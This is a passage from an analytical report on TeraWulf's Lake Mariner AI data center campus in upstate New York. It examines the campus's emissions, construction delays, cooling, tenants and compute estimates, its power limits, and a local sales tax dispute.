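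The bigger difficulty is scale. All the wind and grid-connected solar plants upstate produced 6,924 GWh in 2025. To run a 500 MW campus on wind and solar power that would otherwise be wasted, the grid would need to be wasting an additional amount equal to 63% of that output, at a steady rate day and night. There is no evidence in NYISO's figures of waste close to this scale.

A bitcoin mine could run only when there is surplus power, but TeraWulf's average load of about 156 MW in 2025 shows that it did not. The company reported 238 grid-support events that year, which reduced its use by 14.9 GWh, about 1% of the year's total. It may also have shut down in other hours when power was expensive. The AI buildings will be even less flexible. TeraWulf has designed them without backup diesel generators, which avoids some pollution but means they cannot switch to diesel when the grid is short of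 power.

Over a longer period, new demand might lead developers to build new clean plants, and then the all-gas assumption would be too pessimistic. But New York has added only 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2019, not yet enough to replace the 4.4 gigawatts it has lost.

### What 500 MW would emit

The campus's estimated emissions depend heavily on the method used. A constant load of 500 MW would use 4.38 million MWh a year, which is a high estimate because computers rarely all run at full power. A rough estimate of emissions uses NYISO's 2025 data for the fossil-fuel share of generation, 12% upstate and 53% statewide, and assumes that fossil-fuel plants emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Official emission rates give a better estimate. EIA's *New York Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) gives a statewide rate of 537 pounds per megawatt-hour in 2024. For gas, the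 emission rate of NYPA's own fossil-fuel plants is a reasonable substitute.

| Method | Rough estimate (million tonnes a year) | Official rate (tonnes per MWh) | Result with official rate (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstate average | 0.22 | 0.110 (EPA, 2023) | 0.48 |
| Statewide average | 0.92 | 0.244 (EIA, 2024) | 1.07 |
| Gas plants supply all of it | 1.75 | 0.411 (New York Power Authority, 2024) | 1.80 |

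The official rate gives a result more than twice the upstate one, mainly because EPA draws the region's boundaries differently. EPA's upstate New York includes the Albany area and much of the Hudson Valley, which have large gas plants and which NYISO counts as downstate. So even the federal rate most favorable to TeraWulf implies about twice the emissions that its advertised percentage does. If TeraWulf or its tenants bought certificates for every megawatt-hour, the market-based result would be zero, though the same power plants might be running.

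An AI company could properly use the 0.48 million tonnes when reporting its emissions for the year. The 1.80 million figure is more accurate for deciding whether to allow a campus like this, at least until New York builds clean plants faster. The old coal plant probably emitted about 0.6 million tonnes in 2018, at the typical coal rate of roughly one tonne per megawatt-hour. It emitted far more per unit of electricity, but it was hardly running by then.

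## The buildings, the tenants and the planned expansion

Lake Mariner still draws far less than 500 MW. In the third quarter of 2026, TeraWulf earned rent on 102 MW of critical IT capacity there, less than a quarter of the 438 MW it has leased out. The other 336 MW is in two large buildings, CB-4 and CB-5, which the company was still finishing in November.

### How an AI building differs from a mine

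A bitcoin mining hall mainly has to bring in electricity and let hot air out. Each machine is slightly bigger than a shoebox, draws a few kilowatts and has its own fans. Mining can stop at any moment, so the hall needs no backup power. AI tenants, however, pay for computers that run around the clock, and a sudden power cut can interrupt thousands of chips working on the same job.

AI servers also pack much more power into each rack. CB-4 will hold 168 MW of computers in a building of 330,000 square feet, or about 500 watts per square foot, corridors included. Inside the racks the heat is far more concentrated, and air alone cannot remove it. The 2 MW WULF Den, the smallest of the AI buildings, has radiators on the backs of its racks to cool the air as it leaves. In CB-4 and CB-5, liquid will run through a metal plate on each chip. (Data Center Richness calls the Den a proof of concept for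 crypto mining, but TeraWulf's plans in 2024 presented it as a trial for AI.)

TeraWulf says it is repurposing parts of its mining infrastructure for AI, but the main AI buildings are new construction. The campus could reuse its grid connection, substation and industrial land, though a mining hall has little else that an AI tenant wants. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026), an outside estimate from August, crews began clearing land for CB-3 in June 2025, two months before Fluidstack signed its leases. At CB-4, they drove pilings 16 feet into bedrock to support 5,600 tons of steel, including a rooftop structure for dozens of cooling units.

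It is unclear what backup power the new buildings have. TeraWulf's stated design has no diesel generators, yet Epoch AI reported that crews were still installing a row of backup generators beside CB-4 in July. Epoch AI may have misidentified them. Its *Methodology* says researchers identify generators in satellite images as rectangular units in a row along the side of a building. That would also describe the large skids of battery equipment that Data Center Richness saw arriving at CB-4. These hold uninterruptible power supplies, which take over instantly when the grid fails but usually last only minutes. If there are no generators, a longer outage would stop the computers, so the tenants rely heavily on the two 345 kV lines.

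### Cooling and water

The liquid in the closed cooling loop carries heat from the chips to coils on the roof, where fans blow outside air across them, and then returns to the racks. Epoch AI identified the rooftop equipment as dry coolers, which do not evaporate water. This supports TeraWulf's statement that it takes no cooling water from Lake Ontario, since a sealed system needs only occasional topping up.

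Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. The fans run hardest on hot afternoons, so cooling the campus uses the most power when New York's grid is under the most strain.

### What TeraWulf has delivered

The table compares the dates that TeraWulf gave for each building with what happened. The capacities are critical IT megawatts.

| Building | Capacity (MW) | Tenant | Earlier date | Actual or latest date |
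|---|---|---|---|---|
| WULF Den | 2 | Core42 | Unclear | Lease began in July or August 2025 |
| CB-1 | 16 | Core42 | Unclear | Lease began in July or August 2025 |
| CB-2 | 42 | Core42 | Near the end of 2025 | Half running by February 2026, all of it by the end of March |
| CB-3 | 42 | Fluidstack | First half of 2026, later mid-May | Lease began July 13, 2026 |
| CB-4 | 168 | Fluidstack | Third quarter of 2026 | Two of four halls had power in November, with the rest due by the end of the year |
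| CB-5 | 168 | Fluidstack | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Due by the end of March 2027 |
| Total | 438 | | | |

These delays are about two or three months per building, which is short for projects of this size. CB-4 may still meet its original deadline. *TeraWulf to Lease New York Site to Fluidstack* (Oladimeji, 2025) reported that the first agreements with Fluidstack called for 200 MW by the end of 2026, which CB-3 and CB-4 together would provide. Construction has been fast. The first steel at CB-4 went up in early January, and *TeraWulf Completes Latest Data Center at New York’s Lake Mariner Campus* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported that the last beam was in place by March.

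TeraWulf attributes at least some of the delay to its tenants. On a call with investors in November 2025, the company promised CB-2 near the end of the year, subject to the tenant's fit-out requests, according to AllMind AI's transcript, *Q3 2025 TeraWulf Inc Earnings Call* (2025). In February 2026, TeraWulf said that tenants had wanted improvements beyond the original lease specifications and that it had rescheduled some of the work to accommodate them. This is plausible, but there is no account from the tenants to compare it with.

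The company was less open about CB-5. In its first-quarter results, published in May, TeraWulf (2026) still expected to deliver CB-4 and CB-5, and start collecting rent on them, before the end of the year. In August, it said that CB-5 "remains targeted to begin phased delivery in early 2027", which implies that the date had not changed. Epoch AI had predicted the delay in July. It judged TeraWulf's schedule optimistic, based on the pace of work at CB-4 and on other large projects, and expected CB-5 to reach full capacity at the end of March 2027, which is now also TeraWulf's date.

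In early November, Griffin reported that Fluidstack's equipment was in place in the first two halls of CB-4 and that TeraWulf expected rent from them soon. As of early December, no one had publicly reported that the other two halls were running. TeraWulf put the total cost at about $8.9 million per critical IT megawatt, or $3.9 billion for the 438 MW, and had spent about $2.9 billion of it by the end of September. These figures exclude the tenants' computers.

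### The tenants and their chips

The companies that signed the leases may not be the ones using the computers. Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* (2026) lists Core42's parent, G42, as the likely user of CB-1 and CB-2, and estimates that the two buildings contain Nvidia B200 chips. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to use TPU v7 chips, Google's own AI processors, in Fluidstack's buildings.

The evidence that Anthropic uses the buildings in Barker is indirect. Epoch AI relies on a trade press article suggesting that Fluidstack would install Google chips at Lake Mariner, and on Anthropic's announcement of a partnership with Fluidstack that included data centers in New York. TeraWulf also said in May that it was coordinating deliveries with both Fluidstack and Google, which is consistent with Anthropic using the site. Anthropic has since leased TeraWulf's Kentucky campus directly, but that does not show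 who uses the Barker buildings. Google has guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations in return for warrants equivalent to 14% of TeraWulf's shares.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match a site's peak speed. Its researchers usually start by counting the cooling units and their fans in satellite images. They estimate how much heat this equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. They then infer which chips the owner was likely installing at the time, and divide the power by what each chip and its supporting equipment would draw. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

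At Lake Mariner, however, Epoch AI's power figures for the five main buildings are the same as TeraWulf's. Epoch AI evidently took them from the company and used the images mostly to check progress, so its estimates do not independently confirm TeraWulf's figures.

By early September, Epoch AI estimated the campus's computing power at 131,000 H100-equivalents, with 72,000 in Core42's buildings and 59,000 in CB-3. It projected about 599,000 once CB-5 is full, down from 1,046,000 in its July projection for the same amount of power. The July projection assumed roughly 2,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt in CB-4 and 3,100 in CB-5, while the later one uses about 1,400 throughout. Epoch AI had presumably expected newer, more efficient chips in the last two buildings. Changing that one assumption cut the projected computing power by over 40%, so the computing projection is much less certain than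 the projected power capacity.

It is also hard to tell whether a finished building is in use. TeraWulf reported that all 60 MW for Core42 had power and was earning revenue by March 31, 2026, but a drone video that Epoch AI cited showed no cooling fans moving at CB-2 on May 8. Cool weather probably doesn't explain this, because several fans were turning the same day at CB-3, two months before its lease began. CB-3 may have been undergoing tests while CB-2 still lacked chips or work. A landlord can start charging rent when it hands over a working building, even if the tenant has not switched on the computers. One video cannot show how long CB-2 was idle, but it is a good reason not to assume that leased capacity is in use.

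### Whether 500 megawatts is enough

Figures from Lake Mariner itself give a closer estimate of the gross power that the AI buildings need than the ratios at TeraWulf's other campuses. The Fluidstack deal of August 2025 covers more than 200 MW for the computers and about 250 MW gross. Core42's first two buildings have the same ratio. They hold 18 MW of critical IT capacity, and TeraWulf counted 22.5 MW of energized capacity for them at the end of September 2025. In both cases, about 80% of the power reaches the computers. At that ratio, and at a more favorable 85%, the leased buildings need:

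438 MW ÷ 0.80 = 548 MW

438 MW ÷ 0.85 = 515 MW

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts a typical data center's power draw at about 1.3 times that of its computers, a less favorable ratio that would mean 569 MW.

The shortfall may be smaller in practice because the chips will rarely all be in use at once. The limit may also be somewhat higher than 500 MW, since TeraWulf described its near-term capacity in February as "more than 500 MW".

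The campus had 245 MW of bitcoin mining at the end of 2025 and has to remove it in stages to free power for tenants. At the 80% ratio, the 102 MW already earning rent needs about 128 MW of gross power, and CB-4 and CB-5 need 210 MW each. With a limit of 500 MW, about 160 MW would be left for mining once CB-4 is full, and none once CB-5 is also full.

Mining has already shrunk by more than this requires. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reported that the company's third-quarter mining revenue was 69.5% lower than a year earlier, which puts it at about $13 million. In 2025, TeraWulf's mines earned about 11.3 cents per kilowatt-hour used. At that rate, $13 million corresponds to an average load of about 53 MW, though the load would be higher if bitcoin was worth less than in 2025. The campus still had plenty of spare power then, so low returns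 and the conversion of mining space are more likely causes than the grid limit. TeraWulf now says it mines "opportunistically". A small mine could run on power that the AI buildings leave unused in cool weather and shut down when they need it.

If NYISO approves the additional 250 MW, the campus will have about 200 MW of gross capacity beyond what its current leases need. That is enough for about 160 MW of computers, slightly less than a second CB-4 would need. TeraWulf would have to stop almost all mining to use the capacity this way, because the leased buildings and the full 245 MW of mining would together need nearly 800 MW.

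Another AI building would probably also need new state or local permits. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a moratorium on new data center permits, which was likely to affect TeraWulf's plans in Lansing, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Work on CB-4 and CB-5 continued, but it is unclear whether the moratorium covers additions to existing campuses such as Lake Mariner. *N.Y. Data Center Freeze Tests State's Leverage With Developers*, an analysis by Galaxy, which invests in the industry, says that when building resumes, developers will get no tax abatements and will have to negotiate with communities under a state framework that sets minimum terms.

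### Jobs and noise

TeraWulf employs 120 people at Lake Mariner, and Fluidstack has about 180 on site, according to Data Center Richness. In 2020, the coal plant's owner expected a data center to bring only 30 to 40 jobs. The current total is still small for the electricity involved, about 0.6 jobs per megawatt at 500 MW, and some of Fluidstack's staff may leave after installing the equipment. Twenty of TeraWulf's employees used to work at the coal plant.

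Construction employs many more people, with 1,200 to 1,600 contractors on site on a typical day. Most of those jobs will end in 2027 unless TeraWulf starts another building. These figures evidently come from TeraWulf, which was hosting the reporter.

Accounts of local opinion differ. *Debate Intensifies Over Proposed TeraWulf Data Center in Lansing* (2025), a FingerLakes1.com article, mentions complaints at Lake Mariner about "24-hour noise, unkept promises, and minimal oversight." Kevin Schuler, a spokesman for Niagara County, said in 2026 that there was little opposition to reusing a coal plant for a data center. His view carries some weight because the county was in a dispute with TeraWulf at the time and had no obvious reason to favor the company. Both accounts could be accurate, since people can accept a data center and still object to its noise.

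TeraWulf acknowledges that noise from the mining machines was a concern in Barker. It added noise-reduction measures to the mine and chose cooling equipment designed to run quietly for the new buildings. Replacing thousands of small, fast fans with larger ones and the decline of mining should both help. But CB-4 and CB-5 will have dozens of cooling units on their roofs, and they have not yet run at full load through a summer. Sound measurements at neighboring homes before and after the change would show whether the noise fell.

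### The sales tax dispute

The biggest local argument is now about sales tax. In February 2026, TeraWulf told Niagara County that it did not plan to pay sales tax on equipment and supplies for its expansion. The company relies on a state exemption, created in 2000, for data centers that provide "internet website services", according to Government Technology's *Dial-Up Era Tax Break Could Cost New York on Data Centers* (2026), a reprint of a Syracuse.com investigation.

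TeraWulf's lawyer wrote that the exemption applies "regardless of the scale of the facility." That may be right, but the county mainly objects to the kind of service the facility provides. In 2014 the state tax department said the exemption was for data centers that give customers' web pages uninterrupted internet access. Mining bitcoin or training an AI model does not seem to fit that description well. Running a chatbot that people use through a website comes closer, though TeraWulf supplies only the building and power. The county manager, Richard Updegrove, asked the department several times whether TeraWulf qualified and got no answer. The department says tax secrecy laws prevent it from discussing individual companies.

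The county's share of the sales tax is 4%, which brings in about $100 million a year from all sources. Most of the money at stake at Lake Mariner is in the computers rather than the buildings. In Epoch AI's general cost model, servers and networking cost about $26 million per megawatt, or $11.3 billion for the five main buildings. A 4% tax on that would be about $450 million, more than four years of the county's sales tax revenue. This is only a rough upper estimate for the computers, and tenants or their financing partners probably buy most of them. How tenants' purchases are treated may therefore matter more than TeraWulf's own claim.

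In August 2026, Niagara County (2026) called on Hochul to order an audit of the exemption, including a review of whether AI and cryptocurrency data centers qualify and whether the rules differ for owners and tenants. Updegrove doubted the state's estimate that the exemption had cost it $12 million in the previous year. His doubt seems justified. At the state's own 4% rate, $12 million represents $300 million of purchases across New York. Schneider Electric and its cooling subsidiary Motivair have delivered more than $290 million of equipment to Lake Mariner alone, though perhaps not all in one year.

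The county legislature has hired a law firm and authorized legal action against Lake Mariner. Two state lawmakers have proposed repealing the exemption, and Hochul has said the state may act on it in 2027. Repeal might come too late for Niagara County, because TeraWulf expects to finish CB-5 by the end of March and the tenants will have bought most of their computers by then.
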